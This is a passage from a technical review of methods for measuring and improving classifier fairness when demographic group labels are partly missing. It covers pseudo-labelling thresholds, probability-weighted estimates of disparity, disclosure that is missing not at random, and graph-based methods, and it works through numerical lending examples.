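4. Count the labelled and accepted photographs of blond men. For every other subgroup, set the threshold so that its total is no higher. Repeat this as training continues.
5. After training, predict the sex of everyone in the unlabelled set and keep all the predictions, whatever their confidence.
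6. Train the task classifier on these predicted groups with Group DRO, which concentrates on the subgroup with the highest loss. Use the labelled set to choose the best version.

FairDSR's main variant uses its cutoff to choose who stays in the task classifier's training data, but SSA's thresholds affect only the attribute classifier. SSA therefore still trains the task classifier on a blond man whose predicted sex is uncertain, though it may label him as a woman.

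Nam and colleagues tested the thresholds with 993 labelled CelebA photographs, half of them for training. Only eight of the 993 showed blond men. With a single threshold of 95%, the classifier accepted about 105,000 pseudo-labels, but only 712 were for blond men. It also confidently labelled 15,344 photographs as blond women, more than the 15,240 that existed, so some of these must have been blond men. With separate thresholds, each subgroup contributed between 501 and 716 photographs.

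The table shows how often each version of the attribute classifier predicted the right sex:

| Training | Non-blond women | Non-blond men | Blond women | Blond men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled photographs only | 88.0% | 89.7% | 96.3% | 68.7% |
| Unlabelled added, one threshold | 92.2% | 94.2% | 98.4% | 67.8% |
| Unlabelled added, separate thresholds | 83.3% | 90.6% | 92.7% | 75.7% |

With one threshold, adding unlabelled photographs improved accuracy for every subgroup except blond men, which is the pattern Zhu and colleagues describe. Separate thresholds raised accuracy for blond men by eight points but lowered it for every other subgroup. Overall accuracy, weighted by subgroup size, was about 88% with separate thresholds, compared with 94% with one. A developer who chose the attribute classifier by overall accuracy would therefore have picked the single threshold, which was less accurate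 for blond men, the smallest subgroup.

With twice as many labelled examples, including 18 blond men, a single threshold did raise accuracy for blond men, from 70.4% to 76.4%. Separate thresholds raised it to 83.6%. Nam and colleagues make these comparisons only for the attribute classifier, so they do not show how much separate thresholds improve the final task classifier.

### SSA's results and later comparisons

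Nam and colleagues tested the complete method on CelebA and three other datasets. Waterbirds places pictures of birds on misleading backgrounds. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. CivilComments is a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. They took the group labels from each dataset's validation data. The table gives accuracy in the subgroup where it is lowest. JTT is an earlier method that gives more weight to records an initial model gets wrong, and uses group labels only to choose its settings.

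| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| SSA, all validation labels | 89.0% | 89.8% | 76.6% | 69.9% |
| SSA, 5% of validation labels | 87.1% | 86.7% | 76.5% | 69.5% |
| Group DRO, all true groups | 89.2% | 88.5% | 76.6% | 69.1% |

SSA performed nearly as well as training with every true group label. The validation labels cover about 11% of the combined training and validation data on CelebA and 29% on MultiNLI, so they are not especially scarce. The results with only 5% of those labels are more relevant to the lender, because they required labels for just 0.5% of the data on CelebA and 1.4% on MultiNLI. With these, SSA was about two points behind Group DRO on the two image datasets and level with it on the two text datasets. Compared with ordinary training, average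 accuracy fell from 95.6% to 92.8% on CelebA and from 97.3% to 92.6% on Waterbirds.

Only the CelebA experiment involved predicting people's own demographic group, since CivilComments records the identities that comments mention. The CelebA result limits the equal opportunity gap. If the task classifier is at least 89.8% accurate in every subgroup, its true positive rates for women and men can differ by at most 10.2 points. The result does not limit the demographic parity gap, because blond hair is much more common among the women in the dataset.

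Later methods have matched SSA without predicting anyone's group. In *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025) use people with known groups to decide how much weight to give each unlabelled record. Their method averaged 82.5% for the worst subgroup across the same four datasets, compared with 81.3% for SSA. DFR, which retrains only a network's last layer on a balanced selection of labelled records, averaged 81.5%. SSA still had the best result on CelebA.

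*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to training records that resemble labelled examples from chosen subgroups, mainly small ones. The method scored 90.9% on Waterbirds, 90.4% on CelebA and 71.0% on CivilComments, between 0.6 and 1.9 points above SSA. Both papers list the SSA figures that Nam and colleagues published, so these small differences may partly reflect different experimental conditions.

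Jo and colleagues also found that Group DRO handles wrong outcome labels poorly. When they flipped 30% of the outcome labels in CelebA's training data, the worst-subgroup accuracy of Group DRO with true groups fell from 89.3% to 54.8%, while that of their own method fell from 90.4% to 78.2%. Group DRO gives more weight to subgroups with high losses, and wrong outcome labels also produce high losses. Jo and colleagues did not test SSA with wrong outcome labels, but its last step uses Group DRO, so it probably has the same weakness, and better group predictions alone would not fix it.

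## Hard group labels or probabilities: what a threshold does to an estimated gap

CGL, FairDSR and SSA all place each person in a single group before they train a task classifier. An auditor who only wants to measure a gap can avoid this with a probability-weighted estimate. Suppose a lender's attribute classifier uses only occupation, and its probabilities are accurate:

| Applicants | Chance of being a man | Approved |
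|---|---|---|
| 100 construction workers | 90% | 60 |
| 100 retail workers | 30% | 40 |

With hard labels, all the construction workers count as men and all the retail workers as women, so the demographic parity gap appears to be 60% − 40% = 20 points.

A probability-weighted estimate instead divides each applicant between the sexes:

men: (0.9 × 60 + 0.3 × 40) / (90 + 30) = 66/120 = 55%

women: (0.1 × 60 + 0.7 × 40) / (10 + 70) = 34/80 = 42.5%

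The estimated gap is 12.5 points, which is correct if the lender approves men and women in the same occupation at the same rate. Hard labels exaggerate the gap because they count the 30 men in retail as women and the 10 women in construction as men, and the lender approves retail workers less often than construction workers.

If approval also depends on sex within an occupation, the weighted estimate is wrong too. Each row of the next table agrees with everything the lender can observe:

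| Approvals | 90 men in construction | 10 women in construction | 30 men in retail | 70 women in retail | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate within each occupation | 54 | 6 | 12 | 28 | 12.5 points |
| Men favoured | 57 | 3 | 15 | 25 | 25 points |
| Women favoured | 51 | 9 | 9 | 31 | 0 |

The weighted estimate is 12.5 points in every row, and the hard-label estimate is 20.

### What goes wrong with each estimate

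Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, proposed the weighted estimate and worked out the error of both methods. With plenty of data, the error in the weighted approval rate of group u is

−E[Cov(1(A = u), Ŷ | Z)] / P(A = u)

Here Z stands for the features that predict the group, and 1(A = u) is 1 for members of group u and 0 for everyone else. The covariance measures whether members get more approvals than other people with the same features. In the row where the lender favours men, it is 0.57 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.03 in construction and 0.15 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.03 in retail. The men's estimated rate is too low by 0.03/0.6, or 5 points, and the women's is too high by 0.03/0.4, or 7.5 points, which together account for the missing 12.5 points.

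The covariance is zero whenever the features in Z completely determine the decision. Chen and colleagues note that this happens when the decision comes from a machine learning model and Z includes all the model's inputs. A lender auditing its own task classifier can therefore estimate the demographic parity gap without bias, if its attribute classifier uses the same features and gives accurate probabilities for every combination of them. That accuracy is hard to achieve with 200 group labels. The argument does not extend to the equal opportunity gap, because the features do not determine who would repay, as in the earlier example with two worlds.

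The error with hard labels has two sources. If an auditor labels people only when their probability exceeds a threshold and leaves out the rest, Chen and colleagues' formula for the error in a group's approval rate simplifies to

Δ₁ × (share of the people with the label who are not members) − Δ₂ × (share of members who do not get the label)

Δ₁ is the approval rate of people who are wrongly given the label minus that of members who are correctly given it. Δ₂ is the approval rate of members who don't get the label minus that of members who do. For men in the first row of the table, Δ₁ is zero because women and men in construction have the same approval rate. Δ₂ is 40% − 60% = −20 points, and a quarter of the men don't get the label because they work in retail. The error is therefore +5 points, so the men's estimated approval rate is 60% instead of 55%.

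Weighted and hard-label estimates can both be wrong in the same direction. In one of Chen and colleagues' invented examples, an advantaged group makes up 70% of a rich neighbourhood and 30% of a poor one of equal size. A lender approves more people in the rich neighbourhood, but within each neighbourhood its approval rate is 10 percentage points higher for the disadvantaged group. The true overall gap is 10 points in favour of the advantaged group. Hard labels give an estimate of 46 points, and the weighted formula gives 18.4.

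### Seventeen million mortgage applications

Chen and colleagues wanted to explain why earlier studies had tended to exaggerate disparities when they predicted race from surnames and addresses, the method used in the Ally Bank case. They used about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which include applicants' self-reported race. The public data have no surnames, so they used the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract as the probabilities of the applicant belonging to each racial group.

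Hard labels exaggerated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, mainly by making the Black and Hispanic rates look too low. The only Black and Hispanic applicants who passed a high threshold lived in tracts where their own group was a large majority, and they were approved less often than members of their group elsewhere. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% exaggerated the gaps further and increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%.

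Chen and colleagues found that the lower threshold gave a smaller error because opposing errors partly cancelled. They warn that these errors may not balance the same way in other data, so the lower threshold is not necessarily safer. Hard labels could overestimate or underestimate the gap between white and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants.

The weighted estimate understated the approval gaps between white applicants and Black and Hispanic applicants. Most people lived in tracts where white applicants were approved at a higher rate than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, and a prediction based on the tract alone misses such differences. An auditor who can guess the direction of differences within neighbourhoods can therefore also guess the direction of the weighted estimate's error. The error from hard labels is more difficult to anticipate because it also depends on differences between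 neighbourhoods and on the threshold.

### The range of gaps that the data allow

Without assuming anything about approvals within an occupation, an auditor can calculate every gap that fits the data. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) shows how to do this when no record contains both the outcome and the group.

In the worked example, there are only 10 women in construction, so at least 50 of the 60 approvals there went to men, and possibly all 60 did. In retail, the 40 approvals could include anything from none of the 30 men to all of them. The lender therefore approved between 50 and 90 of the 120 men, and the other 10 to 50 approvals went to the 80 women. The gap lies between

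50/120 − 50/80 = −20.8 points and 90/120 − 10/80 = +62.5 points

Suppose a share p of the people with certain features are men and the lender approves a share y of them. The share who are both men and approved must lie between max(0, p + y − 1) and min(p, y). Kallus and colleagues prove that, for two groups, adding up these limits gives the exact range of demographic parity gaps that fit the data. The range is a single value only if, for each combination of features, either everyone belongs to the same group or everyone gets the same decision.

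Kallus and colleagues tried the method on a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications, using county, income or both to predict race. All the ranges contained the true gap, but they were wide and included zero. Adding income to county barely helped. The income-based range narrowed when they also assumed that, given the lender's decision, people with similar incomes have similar chances of belonging to each race. Under that assumption, white applicants' approval rate was higher than, or roughly equal to, that of Black applicants.

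Better predictors of race can establish which group has the higher rate. In a second study, a model recommended doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,891 patients whose correct dose was known. Kallus and colleagues asked how often it recommended a high dose to patients who needed one, the rate that the equal opportunity gap compares between groups. When they used genetic variants that affect the dose and are also closely related to race as predictors, every gap in the possible range meant a lower rate for Asian patients than for others. When they added the patients' current medications, they could also conclude that the rate was higher for Black patients than for the rest.

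### Comparing people who are otherwise alike

Auditors often want to compare men and women with the same income or credit history. Kurbucz (2026), in *Identification of Latent Group Effects under Conditional Calibration*, studies this comparison with a regression model:

E[Y | G, p, X] = μ(X) + τG

In this section's example, Y is the lender's decision, G is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and p is the attribute classifier's probability that the person is a man. X contains the *controls*, such as income, that the comparison holds fixed. The coefficient τ is the association between sex and approval among people with the same values of X.

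The model assumes that p is unrelated to the outcome once sex and the controls are known. Occupation then helps to predict sex but is otherwise unrelated to approval. The weighted estimate assumes nearly the opposite, that approval depends on occupation and not on sex.

Let r(X) be the average probability among people with controls X, and m(X) their average outcome. The association is then

τ = E[(p − r(X)) × (Y − m(X))] / V*, where V* = E[(p − r(X))²]

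V* is the *residual score variance*, the variation in the probabilities that remains among people with the same controls. Kurbucz calls the result the *soft* estimate because it uses probabilities instead of hard labels. The worked example has no controls, and the average probability is 0.6. Each person's probability is 0.3 above or below that average, so V* is 0.09. Approval rates are 0.1 above or below their average, so τ is 0.3 × 0.1/0.09, or 33.3 points.

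This is very different from 12.5 points, but it fits the same data. If the lender approves 63.3% of men and 30% of women in both occupations, it approves 60% of the construction workers and 40% of the retail workers.

| What approval depends on | True gap | Hard labels | Weighted estimate | Soft estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation only | 12.5 | 20 | 12.5 | 33.3 |
| Sex only | 33.3 | 20 | 12.5 | 33.3 |

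Hard labels exaggerate the gap in one case and understate it in the other, so an auditor has to decide which assumption is closer to the truth before choosing an estimate. One application Kurbucz suggests is auditing lending with race predicted from surname and address. But Chen and colleagues found that approval rates for people of the same race varied between neighbourhoods, which violates the soft estimate's assumption unless the controls account for the differences.

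### The attenuation factor

*When to Trust Confidence Thresholding*, a companion paper by Kurbucz, calculates how much of τ an analyst loses by using hard labels. Let h be 1 if p exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise, and let h̄(X) be its average among people with controls X. With hard labels, the estimate approaches κτ, where κ is the *attenuation factor*:

κ = E[(h − h̄(X)) × (p − r(X))] / E[(h − h̄(X))²]

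κ is the average probability for people with the label minus the average for people without it, holding the controls fixed. In the worked example, it is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and 0.6 × 33.3 gives the hard-label estimate of 20 points. κ equals Awasthi and colleagues' distortion factor when there are no controls, the probabilities are calibrated, and both calculations use the same people. An auditor can calculate κ from the unlabelled set alone, before looking at any outcomes.

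The soft estimate can work only if the residual score variance, V*, is above zero. If the attribute classifier uses only the controls, everyone with the same controls has the same probability, so V* is zero. The classifier therefore needs at least one informative feature that is not among the controls. That feature must also have no separate connection with the outcome, and features that meet both conditions may be hard to find.

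### Why calibration must hold within each level of the controls

The soft estimate also requires *conditional calibration*, E[G | p, X] = p. Among people with the same controls, 80% of those with a probability of 80% must belong to the group. Ordinary calibration, which averages over everyone, is not enough. Suppose the lender controls for income, and its attribute classifier gives these results:

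| Stated probability of being a man | Men among high earners | Men among low earners | Men overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 270 of 300 (90%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| 40% | 70 of 100 (70%) | 90 of 300 (30%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |

The last column shows perfect calibration. But within each income level, a 40-point difference in the stated probability corresponds to only a 20-point difference in the actual share of men. If men's approval rate is 20 points higher than that of women with the same income, the approval rates in the two rows differ by 4 points. The soft estimate divides this difference by 0.4 and gets 10 points, half the true association.

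The lender can test for this on its labelled set by checking whether income still helps to predict sex once the stated probability is known. If it does, Kurbucz recommends recalibrating the probabilities with income as an additional input. Conditional calibration is automatic for a probability from a correctly specified model that includes all the controls along with other inputs, but a neighbourhood average generally lacks it if the controls include personal characteristics that help to predict the group.

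*When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* gives a limit for the damage when the probabilities drift away from the true shares, for example because the population has changed. If no probability is wrong by more than δ, the error in the soft estimate is at most

|τ| × δ × E|2p − 1| / (2V*)

In the worked example, errors of five percentage points could change the estimate by up to 17% of the true association. In the paper's simulations, where V* is about 0.02, the same errors could change it by up to 47%. Both figures assume that the analyst subtracts the average outcome a calibrated model would predict, but an analyst with drifting probabilities does not know that average. If the analyst instead subtracts the observed average m(X), the identification paper gives the limit |τ| × δ × E|p − r(X)| / V*, which is at most |τ| × δ/√V*, or about 36% in the same simulations. Under either limit, miscalibration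 cannot create an association where none exists, as long as the rest of the model is correct.

### Hard labels and confidence cutoffs in simulations

*When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* tests these formulas on simulated data with a true association of 1 and 3,000 people without group labels. The probabilities are conditionally calibrated by design. Hard labels gave an average estimate of 0.251 at a threshold of 50%, close to the predicted κ of 0.248, and 0.211 at a threshold of 80%. The soft estimate averaged about 1 throughout.

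Another simulation kept only people whose more likely group had a probability above a cutoff, and gave them hard labels. The soft estimate, which used everyone, had a mean squared error of 0.048.

| Cutoff | People kept, on average | Mean squared error | Compared with the soft estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2,538 | 0.454 | 9.4 times |
| 65% | 1,662 | 0.183 | 3.8 times |
| 75% | 913 | 0.076 | 1.6 times |
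| 85% | 364 | 1.303 | 27 times |
| 90% | 180 | 4.722 | 98 times |
| 95% | 57 | 21.948 | 456 times |

The figure of 456 compares squared errors, so a typical error was about 21 times as large. Much of the increase comes from having only 57 people left, and a classifier that is confident about most people would lose far fewer. Squared bias accounts for 7.0 of the 21.9, and the paper's formula does not explain this bias. At a cutoff of 75%, the formula predicts a squared bias of 0.23, but the observed value was 0.001. The paper attributes the differences at high cutoffs to the variability of the estimate, but random variation over 400 repetitions is too small to account for them.

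These simulations measure errors in an estimated association and do not train a fair classifier. FairDSR's cutoff also keeps only confident predictions, but the simulations do not show that this makes FairDSR's task classifier less fair.

The soft estimate did poorly against a simpler alternative, a regression on labelled records alone. The paper compared 500 labelled records with 2,000 unlabelled ones at five levels of V*:

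| Residual score variance | Squared error of the soft estimate, relative to labelled records alone |
|---|---|
| 0.0022 | 394 times |
| 0.0088 | 33.4 times |
| 0.0198 | 7.6 times |
| 0.0352 | 3.4 times |
| 0.0550 | 1.71 times |

According to the paper, the soft estimate does better in the last setting, but the ratio of 1.71 means that it did worse there, as in the other four. More unlabelled records would eventually reverse the result, because the soft estimate's variance is inversely proportional to their number. Matching the 500 labelled records would have taken about 3,400 unlabelled ones in the last setting and nearly 800,000 in the first.

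### Random noise does not help

Monte Carlo dropout's passes give different probabilities to people with identical features, which may raise V* without removing the bias in the estimates. *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* simulated this kind of variation but did not test an actual dropout network. It trained an attribute classifier on the controls alone, so that V* was close to zero, and then replaced each probability with a random draw centred on it. V* rose from 0.002–0.007 to 0.021–0.025, but the estimates remained biased.

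Because the noise contains no information about anyone's group, it increases V*, the denominator of the soft estimate, but on average adds nothing to the numerator. If noise doubled V* in the worked example from 0.09 to 0.18, the estimate would fall from 33.3 points to 16.7. An auditor who looked only at V* would think the probabilities had become more informative. FairDSR averages its passes, which removes most of this noise, so the simulation is closer to using a single pass.

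### A counterexample on Adult

*When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* also tests the estimates on 30,162 records from the Adult dataset. The hidden group is people who earn over $50,000, not a demographic group, and the outcome is years of education. The controls are age, working hours and sex. A random forest predicts high income from the controls and other features, such as occupation and marital status. When the actual income groups are used, high earners have 2.02 more years of education than others of the same age, working hours and sex.

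The table shows the mean squared error over 30 random splits of the data, with the average bias in brackets where the paper reports it:

| Labelled records | Labelled records alone | Hard labels at 50% | Soft estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.11 | 0.27 (−0.44) | 0.93 (+0.87) |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.18 (−0.37) | 1.10 (+0.99) |
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.05 (−0.16) | 1.47 (+1.19) |

The labelled records alone did best at every size. The soft estimate did worst, and it got worse as the number of labels grew. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of estimating r(X) and m(X), but that seems unlikely to be the main reason, because there are only three controls and at least about 28,000 unlabelled records to estimate these averages from. A more likely explanation is that the model's main assumption fails, because occupation helps to predict high income but is also related to education among people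 with the same income. The soft estimate then attributes some of the link between occupation and education to income. The same kind of error turned a 12.5-point gap into 33.3 points when approval depended only on occupation.

Hard labels may have done fairly well because the threshold's downward bias offset most of the upward bias from the same failed assumption. With 2,000 labelled records, they recovered 92% of the true association, and the paper concludes that the threshold loses little information. But if the theory held, κ would be the ratio of the hard-label estimate to the soft one, 1.86/3.21, or 0.58.

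The paper proposes a rule for choosing between the three methods. The analyst uses the labelled records alone if they give a smaller standard error than the soft estimate. Otherwise, the analyst prefers the soft estimate if κ is far from 1, and may use either the soft estimate or hard labels if κ is close to 1. The paper states that the rule would choose the labelled records on Adult, but does not report the standard errors. A standard error measures only random variation, and with 2,000 labelled records, bias made up 1.42 of the soft estimate's squared error of 1.47. The rule could therefore select the soft estimate despite a large bias, especially when a large unlabelled set makes its standard error small. A better check would be to compare the soft estimate with the one from the labelled records, since a difference too large to be chance means that at least one of the assumptions has failed.

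## When some groups disclose more than others

Kenfack and colleagues hid group labels at random to create their unlabelled set, so people with and without labels were similar. Real applicants choose whether to state their sex, and one sex may be more likely to state it than the other. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that removing labels by hand may not reflect how people withhold them and can introduce its own biases.

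### Missing at random and not at random

*Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a study of fairness monitoring in hiring, distinguishes three patterns of missing group labels. Labels are *missing completely at random* if disclosure is unrelated to people's group or features. The paper calls this nearly impossible when people volunteer the information. Labels are *missing at random* if disclosure depends on the features, but not on the group once the features are known. They are *missing not at random* if disclosure still depends on the group once the features are known.

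Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for loans, and the attribute classifier uses only occupation. 600 of the men and 100 of the women work in construction, and the other 400 men and 900 women work in retail.

Suppose 40% of construction workers and 10% of retail workers disclose their sex, and men and women in the same occupation disclose at the same rate. The labels are then missing at random. The labelled set contains 280 men and 130 women, so it is 68% male, although men are half of all applicants. But the classifier still learns the right probabilities for each occupation. In construction, 240 of the 280 labelled workers are men (86%), the same share as among all 700 construction workers.

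Now suppose that men disclose at 40% and women at 10%, whatever their occupation. The labels are missing not at random, and the probabilities go wrong:

| Occupation | Labelled set | Classifier's probability of "man" | Unlabelled set | Actual share of men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 240 men, 10 women | 96% | 360 men, 90 women | 80% |
| Retail | 160 men, 90 women | 64% | 240 men, 810 women | 23% |

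Men make up 80% of the labelled applicants, who disclosed their gender, and 40% of the unlabelled ones, who did not. The classifier predicts that everyone is a man, which is right for 80% of the labelled applicants but only 40% of the others. If the lender checks calibration on held-out labelled applicants, it will find nothing wrong, because those applicants also chose to disclose.

A 90% confidence threshold would label all 450 unlabelled construction workers as men, although one in five is a woman. It would label no one as a woman, so a fairness constraint on the applicants it labelled would have no women to compare with the men. A probability-weighted estimate would count 1,104 men in the unlabelled set, which actually contains 600.

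The size of the error depends on the disclosure rates, which are 40% for men and 10% for women. Disclosure multiplies the odds that an applicant is a man (the probability of "man" divided by the probability of "woman") by 0.4/0.1 = 4 in the labelled set and by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3 in the unlabelled set. The classifier's odds are therefore six times too high for the people whose sex it has to predict. Predictions made with 80% confidence are right 40% of the time for "man" and 96% of the time for "woman", so a single confidence threshold accepts unreliable predictions of men and rejects reliable predictions of women.

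If disclosure depends only on sex, the lender can correct this without any new labels. In the labelled set, 60% of men and 10% of women work in construction. In the unlabelled set, 30% of people do. If m is the share of men there, then

0.6m + 0.1(1 − m) = 0.3

and m is 0.4. The odds of being a man are 4 in the labelled set and 2/3 in the unlabelled set, so the lender divides the classifier's odds by six. For construction workers, they fall from 24 to 4, which is the correct probability of 80%.

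The correction assumes that women who disclose their sex have the same mix of occupations as women who don't. But women in mostly male occupations may have more reason to withhold it. Suppose 100 women still disclose, but only two of them work in construction. The classifier would then give construction workers a 99% chance of being men, and the correction would lower it only to 97%, although men make up 79% of the construction workers who withheld their sex. The lender could discover this error only by learning the sex of some people who had declined to give it. Awasthi and colleagues' active sampling, which asks people for their group, does not solve this problem if they decline again.

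Unequal disclosure does less damage when nobody predicts the missing group memberships. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, simulated audits that compare five ways of training a model on US census survey data and recommend one. In one setting, the largest group by race and sex kept 10% of its group labels and every other group kept 2.5%, the same four-to-one ratio as in the example. The recommendation differed from the one made with complete labels in 44.6% of cases, compared with 42.2% when every group kept 10%. Rerunning the audit with complete labels, a new random seed and a new sample of the data changed the recommendation in 53.8% of cases.

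However, Tomar used the true groups to measure the gaps and choose between the methods, and did not train an attribute classifier. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the errors in the table. Tomar recommends that audits report which groups lost labels, and notes that New York City already requires published audits of hiring tools to include the number of people whose demographic category is unknown.

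### FDVAE: separating group-related information from the rest

FDVAE, the method from the conference paper by Wang and colleagues, is a *variational autoencoder*. This kind of network compresses each record into a few numbers and learns to reconstruct the record from them. FDVAE splits these numbers into two lists. If the group is sex, one list should capture related features, such as height, and the other should capture everything else. The network predicts the missing group from the group-related list alone, but uses both lists to predict the outcome.

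To keep the lists separate, training penalises their *maximal correlation*, the highest correlation possible between a function of one list and a function of the other. Two additional networks search for the most correlated functions, while the main network adjusts the lists to weaken that correlation.

The fairness penalty is a probability-weighted estimate of the demographic parity gap. It uses each person's probability of approval instead of a yes-or-no decision. A network that learns to predict groups and outcomes together could shrink this penalty by changing its group predictions but not its decisions, for example by reclassifying some approved men as women. Wang and colleagues prevent this by treating the group probabilities as fixed when they calculate how the penalty should change the network.

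Wang and colleagues also replace the approval probabilities in the penalty with those of a separate classifier, trained without regard to fairness. In the printed formula, the penalty therefore no longer depends on the task classifier, so it could not make that classifier fairer. Yet the gaps grew when they removed the penalty, so their program probably differs from the formula.

To simulate disclosure, they hid group membership for 20% of the favoured group and 10% of the disadvantaged group, then for 40% and 20% in a harder version. The labels are therefore missing not at random, but the pattern is milder than in the example above. Even in the harder version, the odds are wrong by a factor of 2.7 instead of 6. The pattern is also the opposite of the paper's motivating case, in which patients from some ethnic backgrounds withhold their race because they fear discrimination.

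FDVAE predicted 67.5% of the hidden groups correctly on Adult, and 65.9% in the harder version. Without separating the two lists, accuracy fell to 62.6% and 59.3%. But men make up about two thirds of Adult, and if they are the favoured group, they lost their labels at twice the women's rate. About 80% of the hidden labels would then belong to men, so guessing "man" every time would have been more accurate than FDVAE, though useless for fairness training because it identifies no women. FDVAE's accuracy is also low compared with the almost 83% that Awasthi and colleagues achieved when predicting sex from three features on the same dataset.

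FDVAE had smaller demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps than all six other methods on Adult, COMPAS and CelebA. The difference was clearest for demographic parity on Adult, where FDVAE's gap was 0.068 and the next best method's was 0.084. The corresponding gaps were 0.091 and 0.095 on COMPAS, and 0.107 and 0.115 on CelebA. These differences were no larger than the variation between runs.

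The competing methods were also at a disadvantage because they were designed to work without group labels, whereas at least 60% of each group had labels in these experiments. With so many labels, two obvious baselines are to apply an ordinary fairness constraint to the labelled people alone and to fill in the missing groups with a plain attribute classifier. Wang and colleagues tested neither, so the results do not show that separating the features is worth the added complexity.

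### Predicting groups from social connections

In a social network, a person's friends may reveal their group. A *graph neural network* combines each person's features with those of the people they are linked to. Dai and Wang (2020), in *Say No to the Discrimination*, found that this can make decisions less fair. They used data from Pokec, a Slovak social network, to predict users' field of work, with region as the group. In one of their two samples, about 95% of the links joined people from the same region. A neural network that ignored the links was 65.3% accurate and had a demographic parity gap of 3.8 percentage points, while a graph neural network was 70.2% accurate and had a gap of 9.9 points.

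Dai and Wang's FairGNN was an early attempt to correct this with few group labels. A graph network first predicts the missing groups. Adversarial debiasing then removes traces of the known and predicted groups from the task classifier's internal features. Training also penalises the task classifier when its predictions vary with the predicted group. Dai and Wang used only 200 group labels for about 67,000 people, but they chose them at random.

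Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information*, criticise FairGNN for overlooking unequal disclosure. They argue that disadvantaged people may be less willing than advantaged people to state their group because they fear discrimination. Their alternative, FairGLite, also starts by predicting group membership from features and links. It then multiplies each number in a person's internal representation by a learned factor. These factors are chosen to make the groups' representations similar while preserving the information needed to predict outcomes and reconstruct links.

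FairGLite handles unequal disclosure by giving more weight in the fairness penalty to people whose predicted group is more certain. Each person's weight is the confidence of their group prediction divided by the total confidence for everyone with the same predicted group. The weights in each predicted group add up to 1, so a group with uncertain predictions keeps its full influence, whereas a fixed confidence cutoff might exclude most of the group.

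However, the weights don't vary much. With two groups, someone equally likely to belong to either still counts at least half as much as someone whose group is certain. Wang and colleagues also describe a threshold between high and low confidence, but their formula for the weights doesn't include one. The weights cannot correct probabilities that unequal disclosure has distorted. In the loan example, construction workers would count 1.5 times as much as retail workers, and FairGLite would still treat all of them as men.

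Wang and colleagues hid 40% of the group labels at random, so their main experiments do not test the argument about disclosure. The table shows accuracy and the demographic parity gap. FairGKD is a competing method in which one graph network learns fair representations from another.

| Dataset (group) | Ordinary graph network | FairGNN | FairGKD | FairGLite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card holders (age) | 78.1%, 0.117 | 68.7%, 0.123 | 74.3%, 0.038 | 74.3%, 0.035 |
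| Pokec, first sample (region) | 69.9%, 0.075 | 68.9%, 0.038 | 66.0%, 0.029 | 67.1%, 0.031 |
| Pokec, second sample (region) | 68.9%, 0.084 | 67.5%, 0.036 | 68.1%, 0.025 | 68.9%, 0.023 |
| Basketball players (country) | 66.8%, 0.063 | 65.8%, 0.036 | 67.0%, 0.040 | 72.3%, 0.032 |

FairGLite clearly improved on the ordinary network on three of the four datasets. On the basketball data, which cover only 403 players, the standard deviation of its gap was 0.036, larger than the gap itself. The difference between FairGLite and FairGKD was within the variation between runs on every dataset, and FairGKD had the smaller gap on the first Pokec sample. On the credit data, FairGNN was less accurate than the ordinary network and no fairer.

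### Attribute classifiers trained on another population

An organisation with no group labels, or with labels from an unrepresentative few, could use an attribute classifier that somebody else trained. In *FairLLaVA*, Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026) consider this option for a model that writes chest X-ray reports. Their method trains the model to discard information about patients' sex, age and race, so training requires labels for these attributes, which many hospital datasets lack.

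They took existing predictors trained on two US X-ray collections, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14, and tested them on two others, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest. They measured performance on sex by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that the predictor ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC for sex was 0.95 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.98 on PadChest. The score for race, available only for MIMIC-CXR, was 0.89. Age predictions were off by six to seven years on average, and put 73% of MIMIC-CXR patients and 80% of PadChest patients in the correct age group out of three.

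Bhosale and colleagues conclude that predictions can effectively overcome the shortage of labels, but they do not report training their model on any predicted groups. The results for sex are encouraging, but an AUC depends only on the order of the scores. In the loan example, the classifier's odds were six times too high for everyone, and correcting them would not have changed the order or the AUC. A predictor from a hospital with a different mix of patients could have the same fault, in addition to the general effects of a shift in the data on uncertainty estimates. More than a quarter of the predicted age groups on MIMIC-CXR were also wrong.

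Even a small labelled sample from the new population would show whether group predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The sample must not be self-selected, or the check will have the same selection bias as the original labels.

### Guessing what someone chose to withhold

When a job applicant hides her sex because she fears discrimination, an attribute classifier that predicts it overrides her decision. She may never find out, in which case she cannot correct a wrong guess. With some kinds of data, she could hardly prevent the prediction. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) found that models can predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, even cropped and degraded ones, although clinical experts cannot.

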